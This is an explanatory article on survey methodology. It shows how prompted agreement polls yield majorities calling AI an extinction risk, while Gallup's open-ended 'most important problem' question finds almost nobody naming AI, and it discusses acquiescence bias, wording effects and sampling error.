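# Agreement that AI could cause extinction, and how rarely people name AI as a top problem

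## Two ways of asking about AI risk, and the gap between their answers

Public opinion about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity looks very different depending on how pollsters ask. A majority agrees when pollsters describe the danger and invite people to agree, but almost nobody mentions AI when asked to name the country's most important problem without any suggestions.

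In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed American adults a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and estimated that 59% of the adult population agreed with it. The polling company Gallup asks Americans nearly every month what they think the country's most important problem is. In *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of results, the category that best fits an answer about AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Its share was below 0.5% in May, June and July 2026, and 1% in August and September. Gallup (2026) recorded nothing higher over the previous winter and spring. These low figures are more recent than the 59% estimate, so they don't date from a time when few people had used AI.

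The available data suggest a similar pattern outside the United States. For Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), interviewers in 107 countries asked people in 2025 to name the most important problem facing their country. Most of the major concerns fell into 12 broad categories, from the economy (a median of 23% across countries) down to the media (under 1%), none of which covers technology. Some answers about AI may be among those that fit no category, which made up a median of 16% in the United States and Canada.

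### Where the two questions come from

The statement that Rethink Priorities tested was originally written for experts to sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published it on 30 May 2023. The signatories declare in a single sentence that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

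CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help them do so. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, also told the New York Times that brevity could unite experts who might disagree on the specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. More than 350 people had signed by then. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers also hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express in public without being dismissed as extreme.

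Experts who disagree on specifics can all sign the statement because it doesn't commit them to a probability, a date or a policy. Members of the public who agree with it in a poll aren't committing to any of these either. Rethink Priorities warned of its own result that people who agree with the statement may not support the particular policies that would put AI on a level with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

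On the day the statement appeared, the Center for AI Safety told journalists that the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", and cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Rethink Priorities began its own poll three days later.

Gallup's question is nearly ninety years older. Gallup (2025) dates the first reading to September 1935, during the Great Depression, when unemployment, the federal budget, keeping out of war and taxes headed the list. The current wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and researchers usually call it the most important problem question. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) put it to 1,200 adults by telephone, who answered in their own words. People interested in AI have started to watch the results. For example, the Metaculus forecasting question *What percentage of Americans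 will identify computers/technology advancement* invited users to predict the technology category's share by the end of 2025. Their estimate stood at 1.15%.

### Terms for the two kinds of question

The most important problem question is an *open-ended question*, which respondents answer in their own words. AP-NORC (2026) also used one in a December 2025 poll that let Americans list up to five issues they wanted the government to work on. In a *closed question*, people choose from options the pollster supplies. Napolitan News Service (2025) asks American voters about their most important issues in both formats, and economic issues come out on top either way. So for a subject already on most people's minds, the format need not change which issue ranks first.

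*Prompted agreement* is agreement with a claim that the pollster states. Someone who answers "agree" when told that AI could threaten humanity has given prompted agreement, even if she had never considered the idea before the interview.

*Issue salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks, when people think about public problems. Immigration was highly salient in the United States in February 2026. In Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, 20% of adults named it unprompted as the country's top problem, second only to the government at 29%.

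*Accessibility*, a narrower idea, is how easily a consideration comes to mind when someone is asked a question. It can change quickly. A person who has just watched a television report about AI will find the subject more accessible that evening than a month later. Accessibility probably explains part of the immigration figure, which had been only 10% in January. Between the two polls, news broke that immigration agents had killed two US citizens during enforcement operations, and Gallup thinks the attention to those events likely contributed to the jump.

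Another type of question, the *importance rating*, lies between prompted agreement and the open-ended question. Respondents rate how important a named issue is, without having to choose between issues. In April 2026, 73% of American adults rated the affordability of health care a very big problem for the country, and 74% said the same of the role of money in politics, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Both figures can be high because respondents can call every issue on the questionnaire a very big problem.

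Importance ratings show that the two styles of question also give different results on subjects other than AI. The table compares Pew Research Center's ratings with the shares of people who named roughly the same problem to Gallup in the same month.

| Issue | Rated it a very big problem, April 2026 | Named it as the most important problem, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
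| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | under 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

The rows match only loosely because Pew's wording is more specific than Gallup's categories of "Healthcare", "Drugs" and "Guns/Gun control". Still, the differences are far too large for the labels to explain. More than half of adults told Pew that drug addiction was a very big problem, but hardly anyone named drugs to Gallup. Computers and technology, at 1% that month, drew slightly more mentions than drugs or guns, though the difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

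A share near zero in the open-ended question is therefore weak evidence that people consider a problem trivial. Scholars raised this point about the environment well before pollsters asked about AI. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, observed that few Americans ever named global warming or the environment in answer to the most important problem question, and tested whether a different measure would support another conclusion about how much Americans cared.

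### Possible, likely, worrying, first in line

Headlines about AI polls tend to use the words "concern" or "fear", which cover at least four different attitudes toward extinction from AI. A person can think it is possible, think it is likely, worry about it, or think that preventing it should come before other problems.

People only need to think the chance of extinction is above zero to call it possible, but to call it likely they need some idea of how large the chance is. Their worry need not match the probability, just as many people are nervous on aeroplanes even though they know crashes are rare. Ranking extinction first means comparing it with other problems, so the answer depends as much on what people think about inflation, immigration and the government as on what they think about AI.

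The poll by Rethink Priorities is valuable because it asked the same people several of these questions. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 13% of adults would put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, so about 87% consider it possible. Far fewer consider it likely. The median answer was a 15% chance, and the most common answer was about 1%. 68% said they worried at most "only a little bit" about negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

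The 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement and the 68% who worried little or not at all add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must belong to both groups, and the overlap could be much larger. But the worry question was about daily life, so someone who feared human extinction but expected no trouble from AI in her own week would count among the unworried.

More recent data on worry about AI and jobs show a similar pattern. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In Gallup's September 2026 results for the open-ended question, 1% of adults named computers and technology and another 1% named unemployment or jobs. The two questions differ in more than format, because a worker can fear for her own job without thinking job loss is the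 nation's main problem.

The Rethink Priorities figures don't show how many people would put extinction from AI ahead of everything else. The CAIS statement comes closest because it contains the word "priority", but agreeing with it only means ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That is a weaker position than it may sound. Gallup's category for cancer, diseases and viruses also stood below 0.5% in September 2026, and someone can rank AI level with pandemics without ranking it above the cost of living.

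Maria, a hypothetical poll respondent, is 52 and runs a bakery in Ohio. When a pollster asks whether AI could one day wipe out humanity, she says yes, she supposes it could. She thinks this is very unlikely to happen by the end of the century, perhaps a 3% chance, but it worries her a fair amount because she has two young grandchildren. When asked to name the most important problem facing the country today, she immediately says the cost of living, because her rent has gone up again.

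Maria said that human extinction from AI is possible but not likely, that she worries about it "a fair amount", and that it is not a top priority. These answers are consistent. A 3% chance is small but above zero, and the outcome would be bad enough to worry a grandmother, yet she can still rank it below a problem she deals with every month. She could also agree with the CAIS statement. A pollster who asked only the opening question would accurately count her among the Americans who believe AI could end humanity, while one who asked only Gallup's question would accurately list her under inflation.

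Her answers could have combined differently. She might put the chance at 60% and hardly worry, because she thinks a baker can do nothing about it. She might think extinction very unlikely and still want the government to deal with it before anything else, because it could never be undone. Few combinations would be contradictory. She could not consistently call extinction likely while denying that it is possible, and it would be odd for her to worry about something she thought could not happen.

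The same distinctions apply to changes over time. In 2025, a growing share of Americans said AI concerned them when pollsters asked about it. More people can give a worried answer to such questions while the number who would bring up AI themselves stays close to zero.

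## How prompted questions about extinction produce majorities

The share of Americans who sound alarmed about extinction from AI depends heavily on what the question asks them to commit to. In 2023 polls, it ranged from 76% for the least demanding wording to 4% for the most demanding. Those two polls were only three months apart, so a change in opinion can explain very little of the difference.

The 76% comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which reports a survey of American voters that the polling company YouGov ran in July 2023. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for tighter control of AI, announced its launch with the survey. The 4% comes from an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, which asked adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list.

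More recent results fall in between. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a longer list. In an October survey for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity.

Some researchers ask people to name threats themselves instead of choosing from a list. For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival), Existential Risk Observatory asked participants to name three events that could cause extinction within a century. It counted people as aware of the danger from AI if they wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they wrote only "technology". Rethink Priorities asked British adults a similar question in 2024.

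The table starts with the least demanding question and ends with the most demanding.

| What people had to say about AI | Pollster and sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | AIPI, 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 76% |
| They agree with the CAIS statement | AIPI, 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| They agree with the CAIS statement | Rethink Priorities, 2,407 US adults | June 2023 | 59% (26% disagree) |
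| It is likely to destroy humanity "at some point in the future" | YouGov, 1,770 US adults | October 2025 | 53% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | 22% |
| It is one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction on a list | YouGov, 1,128 US adult citizens | August 2025 | 16% |
| It is one of three causes of extinction that they think of unaided | Existential Risk Observatory, 300 US participants | After 2022 | 24% |
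| It is one of three causes of extinction that they think of unaided | Rethink Priorities, 1,452 British adults | July–August 2024 | 9% |
| It is the single likeliest cause of extinction on a list | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | 4% (42% for nuclear war) |

The 2023 polls date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when Rethink Priorities described the reduction of AI risk as "only just surfacing" in public debate. They are still good evidence of how a question's wording affects the answers, but a poor guide to how worried Americans are in 2026.

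### Low bars and missing deadlines

AIPI's question uses the words "could" and "eventually," so anyone who sees any chance of extinction, however small or distant, ought to say yes. By that standard 76% isn't especially high, since YouGov found in April 2023 that only 10% of adult citizens thought it impossible for AI to end the human race. An even larger majority told AIPI that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, which need not kill everyone. AIPI's release gives that figure as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

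"Likely" is a stronger claim than "could", but a prediction with no deadline is still easy to accept. The 53% in the Yahoo survey could include people who expect AI to destroy humanity only in the distant future. Two polls from April 2023 suggest how much a deadline matters. With no time limit, 44% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within the next 50 years, and 9% within the next ten. The pollsters used slightly different scales, so the drop from 44% to 22% isn't purely an effect of the deadline. The drop from 22% to 9% is better evidence of that effect, because the same people answered both questions.

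The answer scale also matters. Rethink Priorities offered verbal options in its April survey, and later reported that an estimated 66% of adults had considered extinction "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage instead in June, it estimated that only about 13% would choose exactly zero. The June question also covered a longer period, up to 2100, but many people would probably describe a 1% chance as "not at all likely" in ordinary conversation. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys, reports similar variation, with a median estimate for extinction by 2100 of 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

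### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit known as *acquiescence*. They may be polite, tired or in a hurry, or they may assume that a pollster has good reason for making a claim. Researchers measure the effect with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of the same question.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a classic example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). One random group of Americans heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. Another group heard that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. A pollster could have reported a majority for either view by using only the matching statement. When a third group had to choose between the two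 explanations, about 46% blamed individuals, 14 points fewer than had agreed with the statement on its own.

More recent work found the same bias in polls about conspiracy theories. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly assigned people to opposite versions of yes-or-no questions and showed that acquiescence makes false beliefs look more common than they are. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, which examines their experiments, traced one puzzling result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents and warned that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem.

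A poll on the CAIS statement is prone to acquiescence bias because it asks people whether they agree with a ready-made sentence. As precautions, Rethink Priorities asked both whether people agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and randomised the order of the answers. 59% agreed with it and 58% supported it. But both questions invite people to say yes, so the similar results don't rule out the bias.

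If acquiescence moved 14 points from disagreement to agreement here, as it did in the crime experiment, the true split would be 45% to 40% instead of 59% to 26%. The statement would still have more supporters than opponents, but no majority. This is only a rough illustration, since the size of the bias varies by subject. A direct test would ask half the sample whether they agree that extinction risk from AI should *not* be a global priority.

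AIPI found 70% agreement and Rethink Priorities only 59%, but this gap need not reflect acquiescence. It may arise partly because Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 12% chose. Among its respondents who took a side, 69% agreed. The difference in populations could also contribute, since AIPI sampled voters and Rethink Priorities sampled all adults.

The October 2025 survey for Yahoo asked about likelihood, not agreement, but its results show a similar readiness to go along with whatever the question proposes. YouGov listed five predictions about AI, and a majority called every one of them likely:

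| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of adults must have said both that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence and that it will probably become too intellectually advanced to control. Few people who had thought these claims through would hold both, though they don't strictly contradict each other. The 53% who thought AI would probably destroy humanity are harder to reconcile with an earlier question in the same survey, where only 47% of adults expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. So at least about 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity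 but didn't call its effect mostly negative.

The published results for the five predictions have no "not sure" column. On the question about AI's effect on humanity, 13% said they weren't sure. If a similar share were unsure whether AI would destroy humanity, many of the 34% who chose "somewhat likely" may have been guessing. The 20% who chose "very likely" are better evidence of a firm belief.

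### Several claims in one sentence

Survey designers try to avoid questions that contain two claims, because they can't tell which claim a person who answers "agree" had in mind. The CAIS statement implies at least four: that AI could cause extinction, that people can reduce the risk, that reducing it should be a global priority, and that the danger belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

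A careful reader would agree only if she accepted all four parts, but others may agree because of just one. A woman who lost her father to COVID-19 might agree because she feels strongly that governments should prepare for pandemics. Someone else might agree because reducing a risk sounds sensible, however small the risk is. Both would count towards the 59%, although neither has formed much of a view about AI.

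People who reject the statement also object to different parts of it. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that summarises other people's polling, 36% of those who disagreed in the Rethink Priorities poll cited other priorities, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 18% thought the danger was not yet pressing. On these figures, a good part of the opposition was about how soon the risk needs attention or how it ranks against other problems, so some people who disagreed may have taken the risk more seriously than some who agreed.

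AIPI's question about a "threat to the existence of the human race" is simpler, though "threat" can mean either something that will probably do harm or something that might.

### Concern about a possibility

Pollsters also commonly ask how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. YouGov first asked this in April 2023, when 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, and has repeated the question since.

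People can reasonably understand the question in at least two ways. A person may say she is "very concerned" because she thinks extinction from AI is quite likely, or because she thinks it very unlikely but so terrible that even a small possibility is concerning. Rethink Priorities adds that some people may take it as a question about how anxious they feel. It preferred to ask separately how likely extinction was and how much people worried about AI in their daily lives.

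YouGov's results show that people can think a threat to humanity is likely without being concerned about it. In the same April poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some religious believers may expect this and even welcome it. For AI, 44% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned, but these similar totals don't mean the same people gave both answers.

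The poll also found that naming a cause makes people more concerned. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. At least 23% of adult citizens were therefore concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but not about extinction in general. This makes no sense as a judgement of probability, because extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction by any cause. YouGov called it an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more probable than the general one that includes it.

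A less technical explanation is that a named cause is easier to picture. "The end of the human race" is abstract, while "nuclear weapons" brings mushroom clouds to mind. The word "AI" may also bring images to mind for anyone who has seen *The Terminator*.

### Priorities without a price

None of the questions that produce majorities requires people to give anything up. People can call reducing AI risk a global priority without accepting higher taxes, slower medical research or less attention to nuclear war. Many of them would see a real loss in such trade-offs, given that 60% of adults in the Yahoo survey expected AI to help with problems like curing cancer.

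Mentioning a harm in a survey question can reduce support for a policy, as a well-known experiment on a different subject shows. In January 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When the question included the possibility that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% were in favour. The risk to soldiers was obvious, but many people apparently didn't weigh it until it was mentioned.

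Far fewer people choose AI as an extinction risk when a question imposes a limited trade-off by making them rank it against other dangers. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 55% named nuclear war among the likeliest causes of extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% a meteor or asteroid. AI came fifth at 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis at 15%. Republicans (18%) chose it more often than Democrats (12%), and adults under 30 (21%) more often than those over 65 (11%).

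This survey took place ten weeks before the one in which 53% said AI would probably destroy humanity, and the same company ran both. The two results don't contradict each other, because a person can think AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity and still consider three other dangers more likely. But the limit of three choices can't explain the whole gap, since people made about two choices on average and at least three in ten adults chose fewer than three.

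AI Impacts goes further, arguing from the rankings that people can't really believe extinction from AI has a 15% chance, the median answer in the June 2023 poll, because they regard several other dangers as bigger. Some arithmetic supports this. If a typical person gave AI 15% and each of four other causes more than that, the overall chance of extinction by 2100 would be more than half. Yet only 51% told YouGov in 2023 that extinction was even somewhat likely within the next thousand years. But the argument assumes that people have consistent probabilities in mind, and they may not have any number in mind until a pollster asks for one.

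The results without a list are less consistent, but in Britain they fit the pattern. About 9% of adults named AI unaided in the 2024 poll by Rethink Priorities, compared with about 17% who had chosen it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without it, probably because nearly everyone in the 2024 poll filled in all three spaces. That should have raised AI's share too, so its lower score suggests that many people find the danger plausible when they see it on a list but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Rethink Priorities offers another possibility, that some people do think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

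In the United States, 24% of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI unaided, more than the 16% who picked it from YouGov's list. The Observatory surveyed only 300 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. Its participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they may see more news about AI than the average adult. Its question also set a limit of 100 years, while YouGov's set none. An earlier round of the Observatory's polling found only about 7%, so the timing of a survey also matters.

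### Where the answers come from

These differences suggest that people don't have a fixed opinion about extinction from AI that they simply report to pollsters. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that on most issues people hold a mixture of *considerations*, which are reasons to lean one way or the other, and never work out where the balance lies. When a pollster asks a question, they recall the few considerations that are most accessible and base their answer on those. Accessibility depends on recent news, earlier questions and the wording of the question itself.

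Zaller and Feldman tested the theory on a 1987 survey that asked Americans about government services, guaranteed jobs and aid to Black Americans. Interviewers also asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and many mentioned thoughts on both sides of the issue.

A made-up example shows how this mechanism can produce a majority. Suppose Maria, the baker from Ohio, has ten thoughts about AI. Three are alarming, including a film she saw and a headline about scientists signing a warning. The other seven are harmless, such as a chatbot miscounting her flour order. If she answers from one thought recalled at random, she will sound alarmed 3 times out of 10.

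Now suppose the question mentions human extinction, and that this makes each alarming thought four times as likely to come to mind as each harmless one. The alarming thoughts then have a combined weight of 3 × 4 = 12, against 7 for the harmless ones, so Maria will sound alarmed 12 times out of 19, or 63% of the time. A pollster who interviewed a thousand people like her would report that 63% of the public is alarmed, even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind.

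Question wording may have affected a poll in early 2023, when Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or harm and only 9% expected more good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and 48% expected more good. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, but it also noted that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", a phrase that may bring hostile machines to mind.

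Philip Converse had made the more radical claim, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), that many people had no attitude at all on typical policy questions and answered only because an interviewer expected them to. He studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

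His claim applies more to some AI polls than to others. Random answers split evenly, so they can't easily produce the 59% agreement and 26% disagreement that Rethink Priorities found. If half of all adults had answered that survey at random, they would have added 25 points to each side. The others with an opinion would then have had to agree by 34 points to 1, which is hard to believe. Random answers could contribute to a lopsided result if acquiescence tilted them towards "agree". The Yahoo survey's split of 53% to 47%, however, is close to what random answers would give.

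In an August 2025 survey that listed possible causes of human extinction, 3% of adult citizens chose a zombie apocalypse as a likely cause, and 2% chose an alien invasion. Jokes and careless clicks probably account for most of these answers. The share who chose AI was well above that level, at 16%, so most of those answers must reflect what people actually think.

### What survives a change of wording

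Defenders of the polls can fairly reply that although wording changes how many people agree, large shares of the public see some risk under nearly every wording. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which asked its concern question twice in April 2023. Critics complained that the original poll had primed people by first asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoting a warning of "profound risks to society". YouGov removed those questions from the start of its second poll, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, and placed AI among eight other dangers. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

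YouGov also ran a split-ballot experiment on a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 57% in the random third of the sample given no arguments, 61% in the group given an argument for it, and 60% in the group given arguments on both sides. Each group had about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as in the crime experiment.

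Embarrassment may lead some people to understate their concern. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people who are embarrassed by their own view will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people might be bad at guessing what others think, but the result gives no sign that they were exaggerating their own fears.

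The reply therefore holds for questions about whether AI poses *some* risk and, less securely, for questions about whether extinction is likely at some unspecified time. It fails when a question sets a near deadline, since only 9% expected even a moderate chance of extinction within ten years. It also fails when people have to compare AI with other dangers, as 16% chose AI when picking three causes and 4% when picking one. Finally, it fails for British adults who had to think of the danger themselves, and holds only partly for Americans, 24% of whom did so.

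All of these questions, even the open-ended ones, raised the subject of human extinction. A person who can name AI as a possible cause of extinction may not think of extinction at all when considering the problems facing their country. In the release announcing its 76% result, AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient as a political issue than other topics because the new tools had so far had only moderate effects.

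## How the open-ended "most important problem" question works, and why AI hardly appears

Gallup's interviewers don't mention AI, technology or extinction when they ask what the country's most important problem is. AI appears in the results only if people bring it up themselves, in words that Gallup files under technology. Between October 2025 and September 2026, that category never rose above 1%.

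### From a phone call to a percentage

Gallup dials phone numbers at random, and at least 80% of its sample must be mobile phone users. In its July 2026 survey, the most important problem question is number 5, and questions about the economy come straight after it (*Consumption Habits*, 2026). The order matters because economic problems would come to mind more easily for people who had just rated the economy.

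When the interviewer asks the question, Daniel replies that prices are insane and that AI is going to take half the jobs in his office. Gallup counts both problems. Because people can name more than one, the July percentages add up to 133%, so at most about a third of people gave more than one answer. At least 5% named both an economic and a non-economic problem, since 28% named an economic one and 77% named a non-economic one.

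People can therefore name AI even if another problem, such as the rent, comes to mind first, but hardly anyone does.

Gallup next sorts Daniel's words into categories from a list called a *code frame*, which had nearly 50 categories in July. His complaint about prices clearly belongs under "High cost of living/Inflation". His remark about AI could go under either "Advancement of computers/technology" or "Unemployment/Jobs", and the published results don't show which Gallup would choose.

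Gallup then weights the responses, because some groups are harder to reach than others. In July it interviewed 205 people aged 18 to 34 but weighted them to count as 311 out of 1,200, so each young adult counted as about 1.5 people on average. It interviewed 704 people aged 55 or over and weighted them to count as 484, or about 0.7 each. Daniel's weight would also depend on his education, race, party and several other characteristics.

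Finally, Gallup rounds each result to a whole percentage and prints an asterisk for anything below 0.5%, which is six people in a sample of 1,200. In July, the technology category had a weighted count of about three, which two people of Daniel's age could have produced.

### A year of readings near zero

The table shows the technology category month by month, along with three others that might contain some answers about AI. The readings from October to April come from Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026), and the rest from Gallup's running table.

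| Month | Computers/technology | Unemployment/jobs | Energy | Other non-economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 5% |
| November 2025 | under 0.5% | 2% | none | 4% |
| December 2025 | 1% | 3% | under 0.5% | 4% |
| January 2026 | under 0.5% | 2% | under 0.5% | 6% |
| February 2026 | under 0.5% | 2% | under 0.5% | 9% |
| March 2026 | under 0.5% | 3% | under 0.5% | 3% |
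| April 2026 | 1% | 2% | under 0.5% | 5% |
| May 2026 | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 4% |
| June 2026 | under 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| July 2026 | under 0.5% | 1% | none | 4% |
| August 2026 | 1% | 2% | under 0.5% | 5% |
| September 2026 | 1% | 1% | under 0.5% | 5% |

Gallup publishes a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points for these surveys. That margin suits results near 50% but not results this small, because it would put the bottom of the range below zero.

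A better method gives a 95% interval for July of about 0.05% to 0.7%, around the observed share of 0.25% (three mentions among 1,200 people). The interval leaves out true shares that would make the July count surprising. If the true share were 0.05%, Gallup would expect 0.6 mentions and would get three or more only about 2.5% of the time. At 0.73%, it would expect nearly nine and would get three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

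Weighting makes the real interval wider. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of at most about 2.8 points, so Gallup's margin of 4 points suggests its interviews are only as informative as about 600 unweighted ones. On that basis, the upper end of the July interval is closer to 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the apparent rise in August. A published 1% can mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) reports that the August survey also had 1,200 respondents, so after weighting, about 6 to 18 of them gave an answer about technology. The increase from July could have been as small as three people.

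The August and September readings followed a summer of widely reported incidents involving AI systems, but they are weak evidence of a rise. Sampling variation could easily have produced the whole series, even if opinion hadn't changed. If exactly 0.4% of Americans would name technology every month, a sample of 1,100, roughly Gallup's usual size, would contain between four and five such people on average. About 28% of the time, it would contain six or more by chance, and Gallup would publish 1%. This should happen in three or four months out of twelve, and it happened in four. The chance of it happening in both of the last two months is about 8%.

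Pooling the May and July polls gives a more precise estimate. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), the May release, the technology category again had a weighted count of about three, this time among 1,001 people. The two polls together had about six mentions among 2,201 people, or 0.27%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 0.6% before allowing for weighting.

Averaging over a full year would be better still. The rounded figures alone show that the twelve-month average was between about 0.2% and 0.8%. With the exact counts from some 13,000 interviews, an average of 0.4% would have a confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Gallup would also have around 50 answers to read, enough to see how many were really about AI. But a yearly average would hide any increase in the final months.

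### Answers about AI in other categories

The technology category can overstate concern about AI as well as understate it. A father's complaint that children spend all day on their phones would fit there, even if he has never thought about AI. So would a worry that the United States is developing AI too slowly.

Answers counted under one heading can be very different. In Gallup's February 2026 poll, 20% of respondents named immigration. According to Gallup, the Republicans among them typically talked about illegal immigration and border security, while the Democrats mostly criticised federal immigration policy and the treatment of immigrants.

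Some worries about AI probably fall outside the technology category. A person who fears losing her job to a chatbot may say "jobs", and Gallup would count that answer under unemployment. Someone who objects to the electricity that AI data centres use might end up under energy, and someone who complains about fake videos under "The media". An unusual answer might go under "Other non-economic".

The weighted counts from July 2026 put a rough upper limit on most of this. They were about 3 for technology, 10 for unemployment and 46 for other non-economic problems, and nobody named energy. That makes 59 out of 1,200, or about 5%. Even if all of those answers had been about AI, which is very unlikely, people would have named AI less than half as often as immigration, which 12% named.

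Worries about AI also don't appear to have increased the share of respondents who name unemployment. That share was 1% in both October 2025 and September 2026, and ranged from 1% to 3% in between. AI could have replaced other reasons for naming jobs without changing the total, but this would account for only a percentage point or two.

The ceiling doesn't include people who express a concern about AI as a complaint about the government. Someone who says that nobody in Washington is keeping AI companies under control might reasonably go under "The government/Poor leadership", which stood at 28% in July. A few such answers would be hard to notice in so large a category. There were probably not many in February, because Gallup didn't mention AI when it described this group's complaints. Most Democrats in the group pointed to Donald Trump or problems they associated with his administration, while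 Republicans more often criticised Democrats, corruption or gridlock.

### Important, but not yet a problem

Even an accurate count of the people who name AI may not show how important the public thinks it is. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the most important problem question mixes up how important an issue is with how much of a problem it currently is. A woman who cares deeply about the economy may not call it a problem while it is booming, and a researcher who reads her answers as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that she had stopped caring.

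Gallup's figures on the economy illustrate the point. In February 2009, during a severe recession, 69% of Americans rated economic conditions as poor, and 86% named an economic problem as the country's most important. In January 2020, only 8% rated conditions as poor, and 10% named an economic problem. Fewer people named one because the economy was causing them less trouble, surely not because they cared that much less about money.

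If Wlezien is right, a teacher might believe that AI will change her pupils' lives more than anything else and still not name it, because she doesn't regard it as a problem today. This also makes it hard to track concern about AI with this question. After a serious accident, the share of answers in the technology category could jump even if people thought AI no more important than before, because AI would now be causing trouble.

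His argument is less convincing for people who think AI will probably destroy humanity soon. They have good reason to call AI a problem already, since any attempt to prevent the disaster would have to start beforehand. If many Americans held that belief firmly, some of them should name AI in Gallup's poll. The argument works better for people who think the danger is remote or who haven't made up their minds.

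How often people name a problem also depends on what else they could name. In July 2020, 33% of Americans rated economic conditions as poor, about four times as many as in January. Yet only 9% named an economic problem, slightly fewer than before, because the COVID-19 pandemic had given people something else to name. A problem can therefore get worse without more people naming it, which makes it even harder to infer what people think of AI from Gallup's percentages.

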